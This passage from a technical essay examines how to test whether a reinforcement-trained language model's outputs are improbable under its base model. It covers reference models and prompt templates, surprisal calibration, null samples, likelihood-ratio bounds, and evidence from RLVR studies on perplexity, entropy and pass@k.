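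*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compared the token choices of Llama-2-7b-chat with those of its untuned base model, Llama-2-7b. The chat model answered 1,000 queries, choosing its most probable token at every step, and the base model ranked each of those tokens given the same preceding text. On average, 77.7% of the tokens were also the base model's first choice and 92.2% were among its top three. The tokens it ranked lower were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Remember" and the beginnings of apologies. The pattern was similar for two models tuned with SFT alone.

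Ranks can hide small differences in probability, and these add up. If the log ratio is 0.1 nats at each of 400 positions, the total is 40 nats, even if both models rank the same token first every time.

Lin and colleagues also found that the two models differed most at the start of a response and less as it went on. The untuned model predicted each token from the text the chat model had already written, so after an opening such as "Thank you for asking! The", it could continue fluently in the same style. *Sparse but Critical* describes a related pattern for RLVR, with the largest divergence from the base model near the start of a response and a smaller rise near the end, where the model formats its answer and stops.

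A prompt can have the same effect as a few opening words. Lin and colleagues wrote one of about 1,000 tokens, with general instructions and three example exchanges, and gave it to untuned models. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the answers on a five-point scale. Llama-2-7b averaged 2.90 with a plain template and 4.33 with the prompt, close to the chat version's 4.47. Untuned Mistral-7B scored 4.63 with the prompt, above the official instruction-tuned model's 4.44. These ratings measure quality, not probability, but the untuned models could hardly have written such answers if the prompt had left them improbable.

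Examples can also bring the effects of selection into the reference. Lin and colleagues wrote examples that imitate ChatGPT's habits, including its numbered lists, which they presumed came from its reward model. After such examples, numbered lists are no longer improbable under the base model, so a tester who used them would lose the evidence of whether reward had made lists more common. Examples for a reference context should therefore not come from the trained model or imitate it.

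The template, the fixed wording that developers put around a question, can make just as much difference. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 mathematics problems. It solved 69.0% with no template, 61.6% after four worked examples, 50.6% in Qwen's own chat template and 0.0% in the template that DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero, which introduces a conversation and opens a marked section for reasoning. (They took the most probable token at every step, so 0.0% doesn't mean that correct solutions had no probability.) The Llama and DeepSeek base models, by contrast, answered questions more often with the R1-Zero template than without it, so no template is neutral for every model.

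The choice of context affects how much of a log ratio one can credit to new behaviour. Liu and colleagues argue that an unsuitable template can severely impair a base model's reasoning, which reinforcement learning then restores. Suppose a base model solves a problem 70% of the time from the bare question but 1% of the time in the training template. The log ratio for the total probability of a correct answer can then be at most 0.4 nats with the bare question and 4.6 nats with the template. Most of the apparent gain in the template would come from restoring an ability the base model already shows with the bare question.

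Yue and colleagues scored both models with the zero-shot prompt from RLVR training or the benchmark's default prompt, and deliberately gave the base models no examples. This is a sensible starting point, because a log ratio is interpretable only if both models receive the same context. But without examples, the base models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical responses, so some of the difference will come from format. Adding neutral examples and breaking the log ratio down by position both help to separate format from content. If a response has a log ratio of 25 nats, and 20 of them come from the first ten tokens and disappear when the tester adds examples, the difference is mostly in how the response begins.

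### Contexts that the tester can't see

All of this assumes the tester knows what the model was responding to. Deployed models often receive instructions that the user doesn't see, called a system prompt, and agents also read the outputs of tools such as search engines and compilers.

Leaving a tool output out of the context can make ordinary text look very improbable. If a model copies a file name made of 12 random lower-case letters and digits, the name has a surprisal of about 43 nats without the directory listing, but may have almost none with it. The log ratio is less affected than surprisal here, because the trained model would also give the name a low probability without the listing, and the two errors would roughly cancel. The errors need not cancel when the missing context is a system prompt with an instruction to write in clipped notes. Both models might give clipped notes a low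 probability without that prompt, but there is no reason for the two probabilities to fall by the same factor.

Searching for a prompt that would explain the output doesn't solve the problem, because a tester who may assume any prompt can explain away almost any single word. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) inserted up to ten tokens in front of Wikipedia passages to steer three models, two Falcons and a Llama. They could make the passage's true next token the most probable one at least 97% of the time. With four tokens or fewer, they could also make some of the tokens that the models had originally ranked as least likely the most probable.

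In principle, the remedy is to add a penalty for assuming a particular prompt. If that prompt has prior probability w, the output's probability averaged over all prompts is at least w times its probability after that prompt. The penalty is therefore ln(1/w) nats, and the prompt is worth assuming only if it reduces the output's negative log probability by more than that. For example, if all four-token prompts from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens are equally likely, the penalty for each is 41.5 nats, while making a one-in-ten-million word certain gives a reduction of only 16.1 nats.

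A deployed system prompt applies to many conversations, so assuming a single improbable prompt can explain many improbable outputs. A prompt with a surprisal of 41.5 nats that lowers the surprisal of 100 outputs by 5 nats each is an excellent explanation. But real system prompts can run to thousands of tokens, and the tester has to think of the right one before testing it. Averaging over 1,000 plausible prompts doesn't help if none of them contains the instruction that mattered. More careful scoring can't recover that instruction, so the tester has to obtain the full transcript, including the system prompt and tool outputs, or restrict the test to conversations whose whole context the tester supplied.

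### Substitutes for a missing base model

The studies above use publicly released base models, including versions of Qwen, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek. Anyone with the hardware can compute every token probability under these models. Liu and colleagues hosted the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3-Base themselves for their tests. OLMo-3 and the older Pythia family also come with intermediate checkpoints. Most of these releases are from 2025 or earlier, so they are well behind the models whose outputs now attract the most attention. Outsiders have to use a substitute base model to score outputs from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the source of "code illusions".

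How much error does a substitute introduce? Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, scored 10,000 texts, averaging 972 bytes each, under a large collection of models. They estimated the KL divergence between two models as half the variance, across texts, of the difference between their log-probabilities. Reversing that calculation shows how far a substitute would typically shift the score of one text, on top of any shift common to all texts:

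| Models compared | Median KL, bits per byte | Typical shift for one text |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and its fine-tuned version | 0.40 | 23 nats |
| Model before and after 8-bit compression | 0.44 | 24 nats |
| Two random models of the same type | 0.95 | 36 nats |
| Two random models of any type | 2.2 | 54 nats |

Replacing the base model with a randomly chosen model from another family would typically change the scores more than twice as much as fine-tuning does, so the tester could easily mistake a difference between families for an effect of training. Kishino and colleagues examined only texts from the Pile, a general collection, so the figures for reasoning traces could be quite different.

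Compressing a model to 8 bits, which saves memory, disturbs the scores about as much as fine-tuning does, but it shifts related models in nearly the same direction. Among eight Llama-2 models, the average similarity between the shifts was 0.98, where 1 means an identical direction. If the tester compresses the base model and the trained model in the same way, much of the error should cancel in the log ratio.

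Substitute base models from another family usually have a different tokeniser, the component that splits text into tokens, so their perplexities can't be compared directly. For example, if two models each assign a 60-byte sentence a surprisal of 30 nats, but one splits it into 12 tokens and the other into 15, the perplexities are 12.2 and 7.4, even though the sentence is equally probable under both. Dividing the surprisal by bytes instead gives 0.72 bits per byte for both. This corrects for the number of tokens but not for differences in what the models learned.

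An older base model from the same developer avoids some of these problems, since it may share the tokeniser and much of the training data. It will still assign low probability to new software libraries and recent slang because they appeared after its data ended. A newer base model may assign too high a probability to the trained model's outputs, because its pretraining data may include text that the trained model wrote.

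The substitute model's size also matters. Kishino and colleagues found that Pythia models of different sizes diverged by 0.15 to 1.7 bits per byte, while copies of one model that differed only in random seed diverged by about 0.1. A small substitute may assign a low probability to a correct but difficult argument because it isn't capable enough to predict the mathematics. It may also respond differently to training. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a 150-million-parameter model converged on TinyGSM programs, while a 1-billion-parameter model with the same pretraining data moved towards prose solutions, its least common format at the start. Rerunning reinforcement learning on the small model would therefore have led to the wrong prediction about the large model's format.

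### Scoring under several references

Since the answer depends on these choices, the tester should score each output under several references and contexts and report all the results. It is best to fix the list before looking at the outputs, because otherwise it is easy to keep whichever reference gives the most striking number. An invented example for one phrase, with log ratios in nats, might look like this:

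| Reference | Question alone | Training template | Template and neutral examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 11 | 9 | 6 |
| After mid-training | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Just before reinforcement learning | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Base model from another family | 14 | 12 | 9 |

The phrase became at least 400 times as probable after pretraining, whichever context the tester uses. Reinforcement learning accounts for a factor of at most 4.5, and mid-training for at least half of the rise in nats. A tester with only the model from another family would have reported a rise of 9 to 14 nats, which overstates the total change by 3 nats, and could not have divided it between stages.

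A reference belongs in the table only if the tester can say which training stages or other differences separate it from the trained model. The lowest number in the table doesn't work as a cautious estimate, because a reference that closely resembles the trained model will always give a log ratio near zero, and the trained model itself gives exactly zero.

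## Scoring an output and calibrating the score

Once the tester has fixed the base model, the prompt and the sampling settings, scoring a text takes a single pass through the model. The tester feeds in the prompt followed by the text, and at each position the model returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The tester records the surprisal of each token in the text and adds them up. The sum for a 400-token text might be 900 nats, which means little until we know what the base model's own outputs would score with the same prompt and settings.

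### Length and expected surprisal

Long texts have more total surprisal than short ones because they have more tokens, and this can mislead a test that looks for improbable text. In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a Llama-2 model on newsgroup posts and tried to pick out texts from other sources by their low probability. When the other texts were sentences from film reviews, a review sentence had a lower probability than a newsgroup post in only 0.8% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The posts had lower probabilities because they were much longer. Written as a fraction, 0.008, this result is the AUROC, a common measure of how well a score separates two groups.

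Dividing the total surprisal by the number of tokens removes most of the effect of length, but the average is noisier for short texts. If token surprisals vary independently with a standard deviation of 2 nats, the average has a standard deviation of 0.1 nats over 400 tokens and 0.4 nats over 25. The tester should therefore compare texts of similar length. Any correction for length also discards the evidence that length provides. For example, a model that has learned to stop after its answer differs from its base mainly in the probability of the end-of-text token, which the tester should examine separately.

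Some positions are also much more predictable than others. The next token might have an average surprisal of 0.3 nats after "The capital of France is" and 3.5 nats after "My favourite animal is the". A token with a surprisal of 3 nats would be unusual in the first context but not in the second. The average surprisal at a position is the entropy of the next-token distribution there, and the tester can compute it from the probabilities the model has already returned. If only three tokens are possible, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, their surprisals are 0.69, 1.39 and 1.39 nats. The entropy is 1.04 nats, and the variance of the surprisal is 0.12.

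With s for the surprisal of the actual token, H for the entropy at its position and V for the variance, the corrected score is:

score = Σ (s − H) / √(Σ V), summed over all positions

The score measures how many standard deviations the text's total surprisal lies above its expected value, which is the sum of the entropies. Suppose one text has a total surprisal of 900 nats, an expected surprisal of 880 and a standard deviation of 40. Its score is 0.5. Another text has a total surprisal of 620 nats, an expected surprisal of 500 and a standard deviation of 30, so its score is 4. The second text is more unusual relative to what the model expects, even though its total surprisal is lower.

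*Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses the same score with the sign reversed to tell machine-written text from human writing. On text from five models, its AUROC averaged 0.989, against 0.868 for log-probability alone and 0.505 for entropy alone. *FIBER* (2026) still uses this score as its main text-level signal. The correction requires the full next-token distribution, which developers of proprietary models may not provide. *Glimpse* (2024) estimates the missing part.

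The correction takes each token's context as given, so it can miss a text that is strange at one point and normal afterwards. Suppose the base model would switch from English to Chinese at a certain point once in 100,000 attempts. The switch adds 11.5 nats of surprisal, but the Chinese that follows is ordinary. If the standard deviation of the whole text's surprisal is 40 nats, the switch moves the score by less than 0.3.

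### Null samples and false alarms

To find out how unusual a score is, the tester draws a *null sample*, a large set of outputs from the base model on the same prompt, cut to the same length and scored in the same way. If the text under test also came from the base model, it is one more draw, as likely as any other to have the most extreme score. With 1,000 null outputs, that chance is 1 in 1,001. If k of n null outputs are at least as extreme as the text, the p-value is (k + 1)/(n + 1). With 1,000 null outputs, the p-value therefore can't be lower than about 0.001, however strange the text is.

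A tester who screens 10,000 outputs at a p-value threshold of 0.001 should expect about 10 false alarms even if the base model wrote every output. If the screen flags 60 outputs, up to about 10 are probably false alarms, and the tester can't tell which from the p-values. The simplest way to keep the chance of any false alarm below 5% is to divide 5% by the number of tests. This lowers the threshold to 0.000005, and getting a p-value that low takes about 200,000 null outputs. If each of the 10,000 outputs has its own prompt, each needs its own set of null outputs. At 400 tokens per output, those sets would total 800 billion tokens.

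Pooling the null scores from different prompts takes much less compute, and the entropy correction makes them more comparable. But the p-values are then right only on average over the prompts. Prompts on which the base model's scores vary widely will produce more false alarms than average.

Informal screening counts as testing too. METR's readers found "code illusions" and similar phrases among 81 transcripts, which contain many thousands of phrases that nobody flagged. A p-value for the phrase a reader noticed would not account for the others. The usual remedy is to pick out the phrase in one batch of outputs and count it in a fresh batch. A tester who tries several scores and reports the most striking one has the same problem and can use the same remedy.

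The null sample must also use the sampling settings that produced the text. In Bao and colleagues' experiments, machine-written texts typically scored about 3 and human texts about 0. Texts sampled exactly from the scoring model would average 0, because the expected surprisal of a sampled token equals the entropy at every position. The machine-written texts probably scored higher because the generation procedure excluded improbable tokens, as many do. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) reports that several popular generation methods produce strings much more probable than human writing, in which each word's surprisal tends to be close to the entropy. Comparing such outputs with an unrestricted null sample would flag them even if the model had no further training.

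Restricting the null sample can cause the opposite problem. If the reference distribution includes only the 100 most probable tokens at each step, a text that uses the 101st most probable token at any step has probability zero, and the test rejects it immediately. The rejection is correct, but it may reflect only a difference in sampling settings.

### Outputs that are too probable

A text can also be unusual because its surprisal is too low. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, with a surprisal of 105 nats. But there are so many sequences with about 900 heads that almost every real run is one of them. The surprisal of a run averages about 325 nats, with a standard deviation of 21, so a run of 1,000 heads is more than 10 standard deviations below the average. Anyone who saw that run would doubt that the coin lands heads only 90% of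 the time, even though no other sequence is more probable.

Researchers working on image models ran into this problem when they tried to recognise unfamiliar data by its low probability. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then gave it photographs of house numbers. Glow assigned the unfamiliar house numbers a higher probability than new CIFAR-10 images, with an average surprisal of 2.39 bits per dimension against 3.46. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the difference was about 3,300 bits per image.

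The same group suspected that such images are like the run of heads, individually probable but outside the band where the model's samples fall. Information theorists call the sequences in that band the *typical set*. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) therefore flagged a batch if its average surprisal was too far above or below the model's entropy. They set the threshold by resampling familiar images kept out of training. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and every batch of ten such images, but only about 1% of familiar batches.

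The two-sided test failed when unfamiliar data had about the same surprisal as familiar data. A model trained on pictures of clothing gave pictures of letters almost the same range of likelihoods as clothing. The test flagged 1% of batches of 25 letters, fewer than the 5% of clothing batches it flagged by mistake. It would also miss best-of-64 selection by a score unrelated to surprisal.

Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024) prove in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* that as a text sampled from a language model gets longer, its average surprisal converges to the average entropy at its positions, so long outputs fall in a narrow band. Text they generated with GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B stayed within two standard deviations of the expected surprisal. A recent magazine article and a text by a ChatGPT model were both several standard deviations above expectation under Llama, while excerpts from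 *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby* were several below it.

The *Alice* excerpt had an average entropy of only 0.11 bits per token, so Llama's next-word predictions were almost certain, presumably because it had memorised the book. We would still expect a sample from the model to depart from the original after about 100 tokens, because the small chances of a different word add up. A long verbatim passage therefore matches the book too closely to be a typical sample. Mudireddy and colleagues tested too few texts to estimate how often their method would go wrong.

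By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that a score falls at least k standard deviations from the mean is at most 1/k². At three standard deviations this bound is 11%, whereas a normal distribution would give 0.3%. The bound is too loose for screening thousands of outputs, and a normal distribution may underestimate how often extreme scores occur, so it is safer to calibrate scores against a null sample.

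The two-sided test matters for reinforcement learning because training can lower base surprisal. In the earlier example, the average fell from 800 nats to 360. If the standard deviation were 40 nats, the trained model's average would be 11 standard deviations below the base model's.

The entropy correction can hide this shift. If the base model's entropy along those outputs also averages 0.9 nats per token, the corrected score is close to zero, because the outputs stay in contexts where the base model has low entropy and their tokens are about as probable as expected in those contexts. The tester should therefore report both the plain average and the corrected score, and count them as two tests.

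### Ratios against a fixed alternative

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed a different fix for the image problem. In a model trained on pictures of clothing, they found that an image's likelihood depended heavily on how much of it was blank background. They trained a second model on images with some pixels randomly changed, so that it learned the background statistics but little about the content. They scored each image by the ratio of its likelihoods under the two models, which largely cancels the effect of the background. When the task was to distinguish CIFAR-10 images from pictures of house numbers, the AUROC rose from 0.095 to 0.931. For bacterial DNA, where the confounding factor was the proportion of two of the four bases, it rose only from 0.626 to 0.755.

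Zhang and colleagues applied the idea to language models by dividing a text's probability under the base model by its probability under the fine-tuned model. This raised the AUROC for film reviews and newsgroup posts from 0.008 to 1.000, because length affects both probabilities similarly.

A ratio can also provide a p-value without any null sample. Write q for the base model, as before, and m for an alternative model that the tester chose before seeing the text. Averaged over the base model's outputs, the ratio m(y)/q(y) is:

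Σ q(y) × [m(y) / q(y)] = Σ m(y) ≤ 1

The sum can't exceed 1 because m is a probability distribution. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 can reach 1/a in at most a share a of cases, since otherwise those cases alone would push the average above 1. So:

P(m(y)/q(y) ≥ 1/a) ≤ a, when y comes from the base model

A log ratio of 9.2 nats is a ratio of 10,000, which gives a p-value of at most 0.0001. A log ratio of 60 nats gives a p-value of at most about 10⁻²⁶, far smaller than any null sample could measure. The inequality holds for texts of any length and doesn't require normally distributed surprisals.

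The tester must fix m before seeing the text. Otherwise, they could choose an m that gives the observed text a probability of 1, and the log ratio would equal the text's entire surprisal under the base model. Every long text would then appear to refute the base model. Someone with ten candidate alternatives can average their probabilities and use the average as m. The average is at least a tenth of the best candidate's probability, so the log ratio is at most ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, lower than it would be with the best candidate alone.

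The guarantee covers only false alarms. How often the test detects a text that did not come from the base model depends on how closely m resembles the real source. Zhang and colleagues' results on text-message spam illustrate this. They used a model fine-tuned on legitimate messages as the reference and the base model as the alternative. The ratio had an AUROC of 0.866, worse than the 0.960 for likelihood alone. Spammers often misspell words deliberately to evade filters, which makes their messages improbable under an ordinary base model too. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the alternative on spam, the AUROC rose to 1.000.

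Even with the perfect alternative, the 64-to-1 limit on best-of-64 means that a single output can't give a p-value below 1/64, or 0.016.

A small p-value lets us reject only the claim that the text was sampled from the reference distribution. It doesn't establish that m produced the text, because a person, a third model or the base model with a different prompt might also write texts that m favours. It doesn't establish selection either. If m is the trained model and we already know it wrote the text, rejecting the base model adds no information.

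The test is more useful when the reference is the checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning. If m is the final model, a log ratio of 9.2 nats is then strong evidence that the earlier training alone did not produce the text, but not that the change raised the reward.

### Adding evidence over many outputs

Log ratios from independent outputs can be added. If the base model wrote two texts independently, the average of the product of their ratios equals the product of the two averages, which is at most 1, so Markov's inequality also applies to the product. Suppose a tester scores outputs on 20 unrelated prompts and each has a log ratio of 0.5 nats. One output alone gives a p-value of at most 0.61, which is negligible evidence, but the total of 10 nats gives a p-value of at most 0.000045. The total must include every output the tester scored, including those with negative log ratios.

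The tester can also look at the running total and decide whether to continue. A result by Jean Ville extends the guarantee to this case, so under the base model the chance that the total *ever* reaches ln(1/a) is at most a. This guarantee doesn't hold for ordinary p-values, because checking them repeatedly and stopping when one is low enough produces too many false alarms.

Separate samples from the base model on one prompt are independent if the tester has the right model, prompt and settings. In practice, the reference is often slightly wrong, and outputs that share a prompt or topic then share the error. For example, suppose 100 outputs name a software library released after the base model's data ended. If the name adds 3 nats to each log ratio, it adds 300 nats in total, but all 300 are evidence of the same fact, that the trained model knows the library. A hidden system prompt has a similar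 effect on every output in a deployment.

If the errors in 100 outputs have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, averaging them reduces the noise only about as much as averaging nine independent outputs would. Spreading 100 outputs over 50 topics is therefore much better than drawing them all from one. The tester can then average the log ratios within each topic, treat each average as one observation and check whether most of the averages have the same sign.

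Later turns in a conversation respond to earlier ones, but the turns' log ratios still add up correctly if the tester scores each turn with all the preceding text in the context. This is the same calculation as for successive tokens.

### Errors in small probabilities

Language models learn only approximate probabilities, and pretraining does little to correct errors in very small ones. Suppose a phrase follows a certain kind of context once in a million times in human text, but the model gives it a probability of one in ten million. The error raises the average loss by about 0.0000014 nats per position, which is negligible compared with a typical loss of around 2 nats. Yet the phrase's surprisal is 2.3 nats too high, and the total for a text with ten such phrases would be 23 nats too high.

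In *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) found a way to detect errors in a model's probabilities without knowing the true ones. By the rules of probability, a text's total surprisal is the same whether its tokens are predicted forwards, backwards or in any other fixed order. They trained 27 GPT-2 models, in three sizes, on the same neuroscience papers to predict tokens in forward, backward or shuffled order, and compared the models' perplexities on 9,413 held-out texts. If the models had learned the true probabilities, each text's perplexity would have been the same in every order.

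Forward and backward models nearly agreed, with a correlation above 0.99 between their perplexities. But the forward models had slightly lower perplexities on average, and this advantage grew with model size, from 0.19 to 0.67 standard deviations of the difference. Models trained on tokens in shuffled order had much higher perplexities. Luo and colleagues traced the disagreement to biases in how the models attend to different positions. They compared whole texts, so they didn't measure how large the errors are for rare phrases.

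A test of whether the base model wrote a text remains valid despite these errors. The model generates text using the same probabilities that it assigns, however poorly they match human language, so a text with a tiny p-value would be a rare output of that model. The errors matter when the tester also concludes that nothing in ordinary language could explain the text. The base model may have assigned too low a probability to a rare but ordinary phrase, and a modest amount of further training on human text could correct this without any selection.

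Retraining the base model with a different random seed would also change the probabilities. Kishino and colleagues give a figure of about 0.1 bits per byte for copies of one model that differed only in seed. By the same calculation as before, that gives a typical shift of about 12 nats in the score of a 972-byte text. A log ratio of 9.2 nats is therefore strong evidence against one particular base model, but another copy with the same data and architecture might give the text a much higher probability. Testers rarely have several copies, but where they do, as with Pythia, they can use the spread between copies to judge how many nats to disregard.

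### Tokens, whole texts and meanings

One strange word barely changes a whole-text score such as perplexity. Scoring tokens individually makes the word obvious, but its probability under the base model is not a p-value. Even if that probability is 1 in 100,000, many other tokens in the vocabulary could be equally improbable at that position, so the chance of picking some token at least this improbable can be much higher. If the base model picks one at 0.1% of positions, about a third of its 400-token outputs will contain one. The tester should therefore compare the most surprising token in the text with the most surprising token in each null output.

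Studies of *membership inference*, the attempt to establish whether a text was in a model's training data, have found that token-level log ratios are also very uneven. Raw likelihood is misleading there too, since a text full of common phrases has low surprisal whether or not the model trained on it. A standard remedy is to compare the text's surprisal under the model with its surprisal under a reference model, ideally the base model it was fine-tuned from.

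In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on 10,000 educational texts and compared these with 10,000 similar texts that they had held out. Fine-tuning lowered surprisal by an average of 0.393 per token on the training texts and 0.331 on the held-out texts, a drop 84% as large. The largest drops came on specialised terms used throughout the collection, which were about equally frequent in both groups. A tester who focused on the tokens with the highest log ratios would have learned the subject of the training data, but not which texts were in it.

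A few extreme tokens can dominate the average for a whole text. In the training texts, about 1.8% of tokens were more than three standard deviations from the mean, against 0.3% for a normal distribution. Chen and colleagues therefore compared the two models over many short windows of consecutive tokens and counted the windows that favoured the fine-tuned model, ignoring the size of each difference. Averaged over eleven datasets, the AUROC rose to 0.839, from 0.754 for the best earlier method. With false alarms held to 1%, the share of training texts detected rose from 5.2% to 14.6%, so most were still missed. A count of windows lacks the guarantee from Markov's inequality, so using it to test whether the base model wrote a text would require calibration with null samples.

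The probability of a token or a whole text doesn't measure how probable the *content* is, because one idea can be worded in many ways. Suppose a base model answers "12" to a problem half the time, but spreads those answers evenly over 1,000 wordings. Each wording has a surprisal of 7.6 nats, while the answer itself has only 0.7. To score the answer, the tester adds up the probabilities of every wording that gives it. There are normally too many wordings to list, so the tester samples outputs from the base model, sorts them by meaning and counts how many give that answer.

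Counting works well only for common meanings. If a meaning doesn't appear in 1,000 samples, the tester learns only that its surprisal is probably at least 5.8 nats. The result also depends on how narrow the tester's categories are. "Checks the answer" may be common in the base model's outputs even if "checks the answer by substituting it into the second equation" is rare. As with the choice of alternative model, the tester should fix the categories before looking at the output.

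The three levels can give quite different log ratios for the same output. These are invented examples for a 400-token answer, in nats:

| What changed in the trained model | Largest single token | Whole text | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One odd word | 6.9 | 6.9 | 0 |
| A slight shift in style at every token | 0.1 | 40 | 0 |
| A right answer that the base model rarely gives, in ordinary wording | 2 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

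If every text has exactly one meaning, the log ratio of the whole text is the log ratio of its meaning plus the log ratio of its wording given that meaning. Suppose an output has a log ratio of 25 nats, and the base model gives the same answer half the time while the trained model always gives it. The answer then accounts for 0.7 nats and the wording for the other 24.3.

This split is useful when the reward depends only on the final answer. At the optimum of training with a KL penalty, the probabilities of all wordings of a correct answer rise by the same factor, so the wording part should be zero. If it is 24.3 nats, something other than this idealised selection for correct answers changed how the model writes. The cause could be earlier imitation, an additional reward for style, or training that settled on one of many equally rewarded wordings.

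## How probable reinforcement-trained outputs are under the base model

A test that flags outputs as improbable under the base model can only detect selection that makes outputs improbable under that model. Reinforcement learning could raise or lower the average surprisal of outputs under the base model, because this average equals the trained model's entropy plus its KL divergence from the base model. Measurements on open models show both increases and decreases, and in the most direct comparison the trained model's outputs look like base model outputs with unusually high probability.

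### Perplexity under the base model

Yue and colleagues picked two AIME 2024 problems at random. For each problem, they sampled 16 responses from the base model, Qwen2.5-7B, and 16 from a version trained with GRPO under the SimpleRL recipe, which rewarded only correct answers. They then computed the perplexity of every response under the base model. The perplexities of the trained model's responses fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses.

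A tester who flagged the most perplexing 5% of base outputs would probably have missed nearly all of these responses. But 32 responses to two problems is a small sample. Even if the tester had flagged none of them and all 32 were independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share the test catches would be 9%.

A two-sided test doesn't help much with single outputs either, because these responses were still within the base model's range, in the lower part. It does help with many outputs. If a trained model's outputs always fell below the base model's median perplexity, no single one would be remarkable, but 20 in a row on unrelated problems would happen by chance about once in a million times.

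Falling entropy is a likely reason for the low perplexity. On AMC 2023 problems, Yue and colleagues report an average entropy per token of about 0.47 for the base model and 0.22 for the trained one. If these figures are in nats and describe the distributions the models sampled from, the trained model's outputs would be more probable per token under the base model than the base model's own outputs, unless the trained model's KL divergence from the base model exceeded 0.25 nats per token.

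Sampling at a temperature below 1, a common setting that makes probable tokens more probable, also lowers perplexity, without any training. Suppose a base model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At a temperature of 0.6, these become 0.73, 0.23 and 0.04, and the average base surprisal falls from 0.90 to 0.74 nats. Yue and colleagues sampled both models at 0.6, so temperature doesn't explain their result, but a tester who doesn't know the temperature could easily mistake its effect for that of training.

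*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* found that base perplexity falls during RLVR, and attributes this to the fact that training can reinforce only the responses the model produces. If the base model can solve a problem in several ways, the most probable solution turns up most often and gets most of the reinforcement. If every correct solution is very improbable, the model rarely produces one, and according to the paper, training tends to reinforce whatever the model was already most confident in, even if that is wrong.

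Some recipes raise entropy instead. Wu and colleagues measured entropy on five mathematics benchmarks, with 32 responses per problem. They computed it per token and also over final answers, where it measures how varied a model's answers to one problem are:

| Starting model and trained model | Entropy per token | Entropy of answers |
|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B, then AceReason-7B | 0.37 → 0.23 | 0.75 → 0.50 |
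| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B, then ProRL | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, then DAPO | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 |

Because KL divergence is never negative, the average surprisal of a trained model's outputs under the base model is at least the trained model's own entropy. With the same assumptions as before, the DAPO model's outputs must average at least 0.29 nats of surprisal per token under Qwen2.5-32B, against 0.18 for the base model's own outputs. A perplexity test could therefore detect DAPO even though it misses SimpleRL. The DAPO model also writes longer responses, averaging 4,989 tokens against 1,426, which alone would make its total surprisal several times higher.

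### Whether the base model reaches the same answers

Most research on what reinforcement learning adds to a base model measures how well the trained model solves problems, rather than how probable its outputs are under the base model. The usual statistic, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems. Over 450 training steps, pass@1 on those problems rose from the base model's 9.9% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell from 67.2% to 64.3%.

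The trained model also solved few problems that the base model couldn't. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems with repeated sampling and its SimpleRL version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a set of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model had missed.

A model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning, especially in mathematics, where answers are often small whole numbers. Yue and colleagues therefore checked the successful solutions to the hardest problems by hand. The base model produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems in GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark. It did so for five of six in AIME 2024, leaving out a case they couldn't judge, so lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result.

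These figures limit how improbable the answers can be under the base model, but not how improbable the text leading up to them can be. If the base model gives a correct answer once in 256 attempts, training can't raise that answer's log ratio above ln 256, or 5.5 nats. Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model's distribution, but pass@k can't establish this, because the base model may reach the same answers by other paths. Their direct evidence about the reasoning text is the perplexity comparison on two problems.

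By contrast, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained to imitate R1's reasoning traces, had a higher pass@k than its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every k that Yue and colleagues tried. They take this as evidence that distillation introduces new reasoning patterns. This comparison is also based on solved problems rather than perplexity.

### Counting what training adds and removes

A language model gives every text a probability above zero, so no solution is completely absent from the base model. Wu and colleagues therefore set a small threshold ε and count a correct answer as part of a model's *empirical support* if the model gives it a probability above ε. They treat all solutions that reach the same correct answer as one. Training expands the support if it raises an answer's probability from below ε to above it, and shrinks the support if it does the opposite.

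In practice, they checked whether a correct answer appeared in a large number of samples, up to 8,192 per problem in mathematics and 16,384 for some puzzles. They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by both DAPO and SFT on the same dataset, with 256 samples per problem. The last two rows below add up their results for that model over six benchmarks:

| Trained model | Kept | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
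| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2 1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 |
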